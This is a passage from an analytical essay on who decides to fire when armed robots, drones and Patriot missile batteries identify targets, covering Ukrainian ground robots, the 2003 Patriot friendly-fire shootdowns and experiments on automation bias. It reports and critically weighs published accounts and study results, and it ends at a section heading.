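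Published descriptions differ on how much the software does. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Combat Droid Wipes Out Russian Dugout and Drives Back Unscratched* says it helps operators detect, track and engage targets. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault* says the lighter version detects, acquires and tracks targets autonomously. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Machine Gun Robot Takes on Russian Assault and Wins* adds autonomous "engagement", which could mean that the gun fires by itself or only that software keeps it on target while an operator fires. The second reading is more likely because accounts of the robot in combat describe a remote operator.

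Frontline Robotics, another Ukrainian company, makes the Buria, a turret for an automatic grenade launcher. It began as a fixed weapon and is now also mounted on robots such as the Ardal. *Ukrainian-made Buria turret with 2 km engagement range* (Levytska, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "people operate the systems, while robots carry out the missions". According to News Anyway, Mykyta Rozhkov, the company's chief business development officer, told Business Insider that two operators drive the robot from 20, 40 or 50 kilometres outside the danger zone to stop small Russian groups from slipping through. At two operators per robot, an assault with 28 robots would need 56 operators, which is one reason armies want each operator to control more robots, the ratio that fan-out measures.

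The Buria can fire from a hidden position without a line of sight to its target. Litnarovych explains in *Ukraine's New Robot Fires Grenades Without Seeing the Target* that the operator picks a point on a digital map, and the turret calculates the aim and fires. Its developers claim an accuracy of about three metres at two kilometres. The turret can also spread a burst along a line or across a rectangle or ellipse, and store up to 256 targets.

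This changes what the operator approves. A Droid TW operator normally sees a person on a screen, but a Buria operator may see only a location on a map. Someone else, perhaps a drone pilot, has to see who is there. The arrangement is more like artillery with a separate observer than a soldier with a rifle.

A stored target is also only a location. If a drone pilot finds four Russian soldiers in a shed in the morning and saves the shed's position, an operator who fires in the afternoon assumes that the soldiers are still inside and nobody else has come in. Litnarovych mentions no time limit after which the turret deletes a stored target.

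### Two men in the fog

The clearest account of who did what comes from an officer of Ukraine's 32nd Brigade, who described a robot ambush near Pokrovsk in RBC-Ukraine's *War of robots* (2026). Intelligence had spotted two Russian infantrymen moving towards Ukrainian positions, and the brigade had a robot with a machine gun waiting. It was dusk and foggy, other Ukrainian units were close by, and the officer worried most about hitting his own side. His soldiers concluded from the men's route and the colour of their uniforms that they were Russian. The turret then fired and killed both men.

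People identified the two men, and the robot may have helped them do it carefully. Only the machine was exposed to the men, so the unit could take the time to check before it fired. But the clues are weaker than the officer suggests. Colour is hard to judge in fog at dusk, and a lost Ukrainian soldier or a villager could have taken the same route. The account also comes from the unit that did the shooting, and it does not name who gave the order or who fired.

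Larger attacks divide the work among more people. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack on five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied buildings north of Dobropillya. Operators killed them using three aerial drones and two robots armed with heavy machine guns.

Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment published footage of a similar assault, according to Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*. Drones searched for targets and directed the machine-gun robots' fire. One Russian ran for a building, and an attack drone hit him. The regiment also heard the Russians report by radio that a machine gun was firing at them. Those reports are better evidence that the targets were soldiers than the colour of a uniform seen in fog.

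A gunner who operates an armed robot and relies on a drone overhead may not know how certain the spotter was. The same may be true of a rifleman who sees a target marked in his sight.

### Surrendering to a machine

In January 2026 a Droid TW captured three Russian soldiers, according to the company statement relayed by Litnarovych in *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* adds that the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade was operating it near Lyman. SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026) describes the video, in which the men, wearing white camouflage, leave a wrecked building and walk up to the robot's gun one by one with their hands raised.

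The robot's remote operator had to see the raised hands and hold fire. This is harder when people do not know they are surrendering to a robot, because they may raise their hands where its camera cannot see them. *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes another case, in which Russian soldiers heard a machine gun close by and gave up without realising that a robot was firing it.

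Drones can cover some of the blind spots as long as their video link works. UNITED24 Media reports that in several cases drone operators have kept surrendering soldiers in view and directed them towards Ukrainian lines until troops could take them prisoner.

### When the link fails

Suppose the link had failed while those three men were walking towards the gun. A robot that loses contact can stop, keep driving but hold its fire, or finish an attack its operator has already approved. The men would survive either of the first two responses, but the third might kill them, because the operator who approved fire on the building could no longer call it off.

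Ukrainian operators struggle to keep contact with their robots even though they use Starlink satellite terminals, ordinary radio, fibre-optic cables and airborne relays, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. Causes include Russian jamming and interference from Ukrainian equipment. Defense Mirror's *Ukraine Deploys Droid Fighter Robot* (2024) lists Starlink among the Droid TW's communications systems. According to Noone, Starlink is harder to jam because it switches frequencies quickly, but Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block it.

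Public descriptions of the Droid TW and the Buria do not appear to cover what either gun does when it loses contact with its operator. If an operator fires the Droid TW by remote control, it should stop firing when the link is lost. The Buria's turret calculates and fires on its own once the operator has picked a point, so it could probably finish a programmed burst without a link. These are guesses based on the designs, which only the manufacturers or the units using the guns could confirm.

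A Ukrainian robot drove nearly 20 kilometres of a planned route without an operator's help, after soldiers had scanned the route with a laser, UA.News reports. The self-driving was partly meant to keep the robot useful if Starlink failed. Its ability to drive itself does not mean it could also fire without a link.

A Ukrainian major told New Scientist that his unit's aerial drones can lock on to a target and steer themselves over the last metres, though an operator always takes part, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes systems that could complete a strike under jamming once a person had chosen the target.

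Letting a machine finish an approved attack after it loses its link is easier to defend for a drone than for a gun on the ground. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that loses its link 100 metres from a truck will reach it in five seconds, and little is likely to change in that time. A ground robot can stop, and it may carry enough ammunition to keep firing for much longer. Before an army lets it finish an approved attack, somebody has to define when the attack ends. That could be after one burst, or when the software no longer detects anyone moving.

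Holding fire is hardest to accept when the robot has replaced soldiers. In the summer of 2025, a single Droid TW held a crossroads for 45 days while drones overhead passed targets to its remote operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). If such a robot holds fire whenever its signal is jammed, the Russians can jam it and walk past. Frontline Robotics wants eventually to defend areas "without humans", Rozhkov told Business Insider. There would then be no soldier nearby to take over when a robot stopped firing, making it more tempting to let the robot fire without approval.

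Even a weak link can shift part of the decision to the machine. The Modern War Institute reports that Starlink sometimes carries as little as 10 megabits a second, which makes for poor video. Recognition software on the robot can work from the original camera picture, while the operator gets a degraded copy. An operator who can make out only a grey shape has good reason to believe software that labels it a soldier, and may then approve the shot based on the software's identification.

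### The "Terminator" drones

In August 2026, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) and UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* both discussed a claim that Ukrainian drones had already chosen and killed people by themselves. New Scientist had published the story on 10 June (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Neither August article offered new evidence for the claim.

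The only source for the claim is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. He said that about two years earlier a unit had launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which software searched an area and attacked whatever it found. Nobody had contact with the drones or video from them. Kokhanovskyy said piloted drones sent out afterwards showed that a couple of soldiers and one truck had been hit.

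No recording shows the attack, and Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test, according to OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest*. Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries did not answer questions about the test. It reportedly took place on an active front, where artillery or an ordinary drone could have killed the same soldiers. If each hit took one drone, about seven of the ten drones either hit nothing or hit something the piloted drones did not find.

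Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. He is developing interceptors for Russian attack drones and wants Ukraine to change its rule that a person must verify the target in the final stage. This gives him a reason to make an autonomous weapon sound effective, though it does not show that he invented the test. He has made the claim publicly, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

If the test happened as he describes, the drones did not need to identify which side anyone was on, because the people who chose the search area had already treated everyone in it as a target. It would be fairly easy to say who was responsible for that choice, but much harder to establish what the drones then did. Small Wars Journal points out that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video.

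| Step | 32nd Brigade's ambush | Buria, as its developers describe it | "Terminator" drones, as claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Intelligence | Drones or other observers, when the turret cannot see the target | Software |
| Identify | Soldiers, from route and uniform | Whoever observed the place | Software found targets; nobody checked which side they were on |
| Rank | Not described | Not described | Not described |
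| Assign | Only one robot described | The operator, for one gun | Not described |
| Aim | The turret; the operator's part is not described | The turret, at the operator's chosen point | Software |
| Authorise | Not named | The operator | Whoever ordered the launch, for the whole area |
| Fire | The turret; the person at the controls is not named | The turret | The drones |
| Assess | Not described | Not described | Piloted drones, afterwards |

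The claim concerns aircraft, and ground robots have more trouble getting around. Even with the latest machine vision, they struggle to cross the churned-up ground between the lines, Noone reports. But an armed robot that waits in ambush or guards a crossroads hardly needs to travel. It has to find people and aim at them, which existing software can already do to some extent.

Regulations may be the only thing keeping a person in the final step. According to OKO.press, Kokhanovskyy told reporters that every stage of his interception system can be manual or automatic, but that regulations forbid automating the last one. He said Ukrainian officials are discussing whether to relax them. If armed ground robots work the same way, human approval is a software setting, and many people in Ukraine have reason to change a robot's software.

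### A new version every day or two

Rozhkov told Business Insider that Frontline Robotics may make 20 small changes to its products in a month and releases a major update twice a year. At that rate, it would make up to 120 small changes between major updates. According to News Anyway's account, he did not say how many of the small changes involve software.

Ukrainian brigades also modify robots when they arrive, according to the Modern War Institute. Workshops of ten to twelve people in their drone battalions do this work, make spare parts, and change radio frequencies and software settings to get around new Russian jamming.

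There is a good case for working this way. If Russian forces learn to block a frequency, a unit that must wait months for permission to change it will lose robots and have to send soldiers instead. Quick repairs can also protect bystanders, for example by correcting a sight that makes a gun shoot wide.

But every change makes earlier tests a less reliable guide. The ministry approved the Droid TW in December 2024, and a robot in use two years later may differ from the version it approved. Two robots of the same model may also behave differently because different workshops have altered them.

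When a workshop makes the recognition software more sensitive so that it can find men in fog, the software will probably also mark more bushes and farmers as targets. If the gun later kills a farmer, an investigator needs to know which version it was running, who changed the setting and whether anyone told the operator. If the workshop has since replaced the software without keeping a copy, nobody can test whether that version would make the same mistake again.

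### Evidence after the shot

A remote gun should leave better evidence than a rifle, because the operator aims through a camera and the video can be saved. Ukrainian units and manufacturers publish many such videos, but they choose which ones the public sees. The video of the three prisoners, for example, was released by DevDroid, which sells the robot used to capture them.

Even a complete video from the robot would leave out much of what went into the decision to fire. The robot's camera may have recorded a clear picture while the operator saw a blurred one. The video will also not show what a drone pilot told the operator, or why the operator believed it, unless the army records those as well.

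Distance makes it harder to check who was shot. Soldiers who shoot somebody from a farm wall may later cross the field and see who he was. An operator 40 kilometres away depends on a drone or other soldiers to find out. In an early robot attack in the Kharkiv region, Ukrainian infantry entered the Russian position after the soldiers there had surrendered, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*. If nobody goes to the site, a mistaken killing may stay in the unit's records as a success.

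None of these accounts mentions an inquiry into a mistaken attack by an armed ground robot in Ukraine. There may have been no such attack, since only a small share of missions are armed. Alternatively, the army may have investigated one without announcing it, or the people involved may never have learned of their mistake.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. That claim seems too broad to cover the ground robots. In the fog near Pokrovsk, soldiers identified the two men, apparently without help from software.

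His objection is stronger when the video is poor and the software supplies the label. OKO.press adds that a human operator can protect the people above him, because he is held responsible for a mistake. Without an operator, an inquiry would have to turn to the commanders and politicians who put the weapon into use. An inquiry that stopped at a Ukrainian robot's operator could miss the commander who sent it where its link was unreliable and the workshop that changed its software the day before.

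## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

No army appears to have published an inquiry into a mistaken killing by a squad-level targeting system or an armed ground robot, but air defence has a fuller record. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed the three men aboard, after the system displayed enemy missiles that did not exist. British and American investigators later published summaries of what went wrong.

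Patriot and squad-level systems divide the work similarly, in that software finds and labels the target and a person approves the shot or fails to stop it. The comparison is limited because Patriot crews watch radar symbols rather than pictures of people, and their targets may be missiles that arrive within minutes. Aircraft can also carry equipment that answers an electronic challenge, which villagers do not. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who was technical lead on a study of the crews' part in the shootdowns, has applied the Patriot experience to ground robots in *Controlling armed robots*, published in Armed Forces Journal.

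### How a Patriot battery decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for the crew. Software classifies each object the radar follows by how it flies and whether it answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only when an operator tells it to, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

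Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Patriot watches a lower and more crowded part of the sky, where mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. But ballistic missiles come too fast for people to work through every step of an interception. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on it.

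### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in Britain), two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. As one began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. A symbol on a Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, received no answer and fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's two crew members, named in the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

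The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The battery could check for encrypted replies, but it did not have the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although having them might not have helped if the aircraft's whole IFF had lost power.

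The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that would probably have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken identification friend or foe (IFF) system.

The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had. A missing IFF reply was also one of the criteria, so when the crew challenged the aircraft and got no reply, they were partly repeating a test the software had already used. A single fault in the aircraft could therefore make it look like a missile to the software and then appear to confirm that classification to the crew.

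The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Some units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could fire only after someone returned a launcher to "ready".

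On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. In his last e-mail home, he had listed avoiding American Patriots among his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front detected the missile too and concluded that it was aimed at the battery itself. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to a US Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

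The radars' agreement may have been very weak evidence of a real missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's part in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close to each other follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce a false missile track. The extra radar may therefore have helped create the track it seemed to confirm.

Hawley says that the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant to prepare for a shot. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot in the rush, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no missile to hit, and its seeker found White's jet. According to his father's account in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, White radioed that he had seen two missiles launch, and they destroyed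 his aircraft in less than 10 seconds.

Accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But according to the summary, as quoted by NBC News, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", the proper procedures for obtaining that status were violated, and the missiles "were launched". That wording fits Hawley's account of an officer who thought he still had another decision to make.

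| Step | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar | Radar, possibly confused by another Patriot radar |
| Identify | Software; the crew checked for an IFF reply | Software; two batteries and the command centre accepted the label |
| Rank | Not described | Not described |
| Assign | The crew used their own battery | The command centre chose the battery; the system used the first available launcher |
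| Aim | The Patriot system | The Patriot system and the missile's own seeker |
| Authorise | The crew, under self-defence rules | The tactical director's order had this effect, apparently without his intending it |
| Fire | The crew | The system, in automatic mode |
| Assess | Nobody aborted the missile | Nobody aborted the missiles |

### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three main shortfalls. The encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Air defence units also shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but crews in Iraq faced nine ballistic missiles among about 41,000 coalition flights.

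US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two that hit friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. Measured against all 41,000 flights, the two losses were roughly one in 20,000. A crew could correctly believe that Patriot almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile and still trust the symbol on the screen far too much, because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. The software's marks in the village of 1,900 civilians were unreliable for the same reason.

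(*Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. It includes an American F-16 whose pilot, believing that a Patriot battery had targeted him, fired at it and damaged its radar.)

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley explains that his team divided the human problem into two parts. First, designers had automated every function they could and left the crew to supervise, without considering whether people could do that well. Second, crews had placed "unwarranted and uncritical trust" in the system, a form of automation bias. The Army's board of inquiry criticised both training that put rote drills ahead of critical thinking and a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

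Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, by his account without effect. He has some reason to present the shootdowns as predictable, but the record largely supports him. Operational tests before the war had also shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, according to *Machine Failing*, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it.

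How much blame anyone deserves depends partly on whether the accidents were avoidable. Hawley calls them "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for inevitable failures in complicated systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways. *Machine Failing* accepts this as a partial explanation of the false track but argues that most of the identification problems were well known. It traces them to a development process in which the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, heard from operators only when it was too late to change the basic design. On that view, the people who left known faults in place bear more responsibility than the crews who encountered those faults in combat.

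### The nine missiles

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, and the board judged the missile defence "a substantial success".

Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, was less impressed. In *Patriots hold your applause* (2003), she pointed out that these missiles were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot could not cope with low-flying cruise missiles. The board conceded that the ballistic missiles were fairly slow, but said they were still somewhat demanding targets because they had a short range and had to be intercepted at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons.

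A missile that gets through can kill far more people than the two shootdowns did. In 1991, a software timing error stopped Patriot from intercepting a Scud that hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Against a large salvo, operators who approved each interception might be too slow to save anyone, and Hawley supports a high degree of automation in that case.

This defence is much stronger for the Patriot crews that shot down the F/A-18 than for the rules that led to the Tornado's loss. The crews near Karbala thought a ballistic missile was falling on an army division, and if they had been right, checking further might have led to deaths. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and fired to protect its own battery from a supposed anti-radiation missile. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles need not have weakened Patriot's protection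 against ballistic missiles.

### Cleared by the rules

Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired "in perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures and rules. It found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

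The British inquiry, however, listed the rules of engagement as a contributory factor, along with the software's criteria and the crew's training. Obeying the rules was a good defence for the crew, but it left open who was accountable for them. The published summary does not name the people who wrote the rules, set the criteria or put the battery into action before its communications equipment arrived.

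In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A reprimand would have come close to making the officer what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for the failure of a system they barely controlled. He may never have received the reprimand, since Central Command announced in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted".

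White's family waited more than 20 months for the findings. His father, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the operators responsible and did not want anyone punished. The published summaries do not mention any lawsuit or any penalty for Raytheon.

### What changed

The US Air Force, which already had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles arrived during the invasion, so the restriction was never tested against one.

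The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which stops the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents. It gives crews the chance to recheck a target, which they had tried to get by putting launchers on standby. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of any IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out these changes.

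Training changed less. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught operators to question the system's classifications, but did not lengthen it much. According to Hawley, operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In 2017 he reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### From a battery to a squad

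A shooter who sees a mark in a rifle sight is given the system's classification, much as the Patriot crews were. An infantry operator with a good camera has a better chance of noticing that the classification is wrong. But civilians don't carry transponders, so a program that treated the lack of a friendly reply as a sign of danger would rate every civilian as more dangerous.

A squad leader with an armed robot could give an order like the one in the F/A-18 shootdown. If he tells the operator to get the gun ready, the result depends on which mode the gun is in. He may believe he still has to decide whether to fire when the gun needs no further order.

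Extra time to decide helps only if the operator is allowed to use it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, far longer than a squad leader may get in a firefight, but their doctrine was to fire early.

Infantry soldiers need drills because they have to act under fire. The danger is practising with a target list that contains only enemies, as it usually would on a range full of dummy soldiers and wrecked tanks. An operator can pass such a course by pressing the button every time, without learning when to refuse.

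## Experiments on how people decide when a machine marks the target

The Patriot inquiries found that crews believed false symbols, but did not determine how often other people in their place would have done the same. Experimenters can measure this because they control when the machine is wrong and can count how many people follow it.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong information from the machine, for example by shooting a farmer whom software has marked as a fighter. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is unwarranted distrust that leads a person to reject a machine's good advice, and it can also kill. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner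 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### An aid that marks friends

In the experiments closest to a soldier's situation, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands in Canada studied a rifle-mounted device that identifies friendly soldiers. The device sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with the Tornado, the lack of a reply does not prove that the target is an enemy. Bryant (2009) summarised the work for Canada's defence research agency in *Combat Identification (15au)*.

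The researchers had to separate how well people told targets apart from how readily they fired. They used signal detection theory, which starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of enemies a person shoots at, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of friends. In their usual form, the two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, is higher when a person tells friend from enemy better. Response bias, c, is lower when a person fires more readily. Someone who shoots at 84 per cent of enemies and 16 per cent of friends has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Someone who shoots at 93 per cent of enemies and 31 per cent of friends also has a d′ of 2, but a c of −0.5. The second person tells friend from enemy equally well but fires more readily, and so shoots at nearly twice as many friends.

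How readily a person should fire depends on how reliable the aid is. If transponders rarely fail, a missing answer is strong evidence that the target is not a friend, but it is much weaker evidence if they fail often. The researchers calculated the best response bias for each condition and compared it with the participants' actual bias, which showed whether people relied on the aid too much or too little.

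Participants were poor at estimating the aid's reliability. Those who thought it reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it. When the researchers told participants the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. The simulated aid differed from real prototypes in how the user activated it and how it gave its answer. A second experiment found that these differences changed how much people trusted the aid but generally not how much they relied on it. Watching soldiers use a sight is therefore a better way to measure their reliance on it than asking whether they trust it.

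### With an aid and without one

In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) tested whether people make fewer mistakes with an aid for telling friend from foe than without one. In a computer simulation, 24 people each played an infantryman without an aid, with a rifle-mounted device that showed a blue light for a friend, and with a hand-held device that tracked friendly positions.

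Both aids helped about equally. With either one, people shot at more of the enemies and fewer of the friends, so they were telling targets apart better rather than just firing less often.

In a second experiment, also with 24 people, Bryant and Smith made the position tracker update 10 seconds late. Participants still hit about as many enemies, but they shot at more friends, even when warned about the delay. Warned participants knew that the display was out of date but not which positions were wrong. This may explain why the warning did not help, although Wang's participants had benefited from knowing their aid's reliability. The experiment did not test people without an aid, so it does not show whether a late display is worse than none.

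A live-fire study found a similar pattern. For *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler (2003) had 12 US military police soldiers fire rifles fitted with an identification aid while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. The aid was 100 per cent reliable in some runs and 60 per cent reliable in others. Its reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot at, and the size of the effect depended on how well they could see. Reliability had no significant effect on how many enemy targets they missed, but with only 12 participants a modest effect could easily go undetected.

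In both studies, a worse aid affected how many friends people shot at but had no clear effect on how many enemies they hit. A unit that judged its equipment by enemy hits alone might not notice that an aid had become dangerous.

These aids mark people whom soldiers should not shoot, and a friend loses that protection if his transponder fails. Target-sorting software marks people to shoot, so a false mark singles out somebody who might otherwise have attracted no attention. The Canadian results show that aids can help, but they do not measure the risk of such false marks.

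### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied how people respond to a robot's advice when following it could lead them to fire on civilians. They tested 135 people in a university laboratory and 423 online, after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. Each trial showed eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice carried no information. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

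When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. When it agreed, almost nobody changed an answer. In the laboratory, people's first answers were right 72 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent when the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen. Online, people changed their minds 65 per cent of the time when a machine gave its verdicts in a text box, compared with 68 or 69 per cent for two machines that talked. A plain military display would probably not remove the effect.

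People who changed their answers may have been acting reasonably. Suppose a participant is right 72 per cent of the time, believes the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, and assumes that the two make mistakes independently. On those assumptions, only the robot is right in 0.28 × 0.8, or about 22 per cent, of all cases, and only the participant is right in 0.72 × 0.2, or about 14 per cent. The participant should therefore expect the robot to be right in about 61 per cent of their disagreements.

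The mistake is believing the 80 per cent. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but a fallible machine may still be better than an unsure human. Nobody told the participants whether any of their answers were correct, so they could not discover that the advice was random. On average, the online participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves. The participants needed the information that Wang's participants got, which here would have been that the robot was no better than a coin toss.

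The robot often persuaded participants to change their answers, whether they had first identified civilians or enemies. They were less likely to change when they had first identified civilians, so the robot was less likely to persuade them to kill than to persuade them not to.

### Cadets and civilians

Soldiers might resist a machine's bad advice better than volunteers do. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adult volunteers in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. People with the least experience of artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

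In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In each of ten trials, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the opinion was right.

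Five of the ten trials were easier, and in these a careful participant could check the advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong in an easy trial, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after statistical adjustment for differences between the groups. (The paper's headline figures of 3.9 and 9 per cent are lower, apparently because they are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, including those in which it was right.)

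This is some of the best evidence that future officers may be less prone to automation bias than people of the same age, but it is weaker evidence that military training is the reason. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice questions right. Civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers, and somebody who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five questions are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also did the task three years earlier. Knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice in this comparison.

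Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. Judging by the number of trials, this figure appears to include many people who were right the first time and had no reason to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but in their experiment both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but it makes a soldier dependent on whoever certifies the testing.

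People also changed their answers about as often in response to a human analyst as to an AI. Among cadets, the rates were 6.1 per cent for the human and 6.5 per cent for the AI; among civilians, they were 11.1 and 12.1 per cent. The paper's summary statistics give overall rates about twice as high, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact figures. Apparent deference to a machine may partly be a general tendency to defer to advice.

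People can be much more suspicious when a machine gives openly moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote of a robot adviser, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody in the robot group reported following it blindly, although people's accounts of their own reasoning may be inaccurate. A target mark looks like a fact about an image rather than moral advice, and Holbrook's participants readily accepted that kind of judgement from a machine.

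### Forty people in a yard

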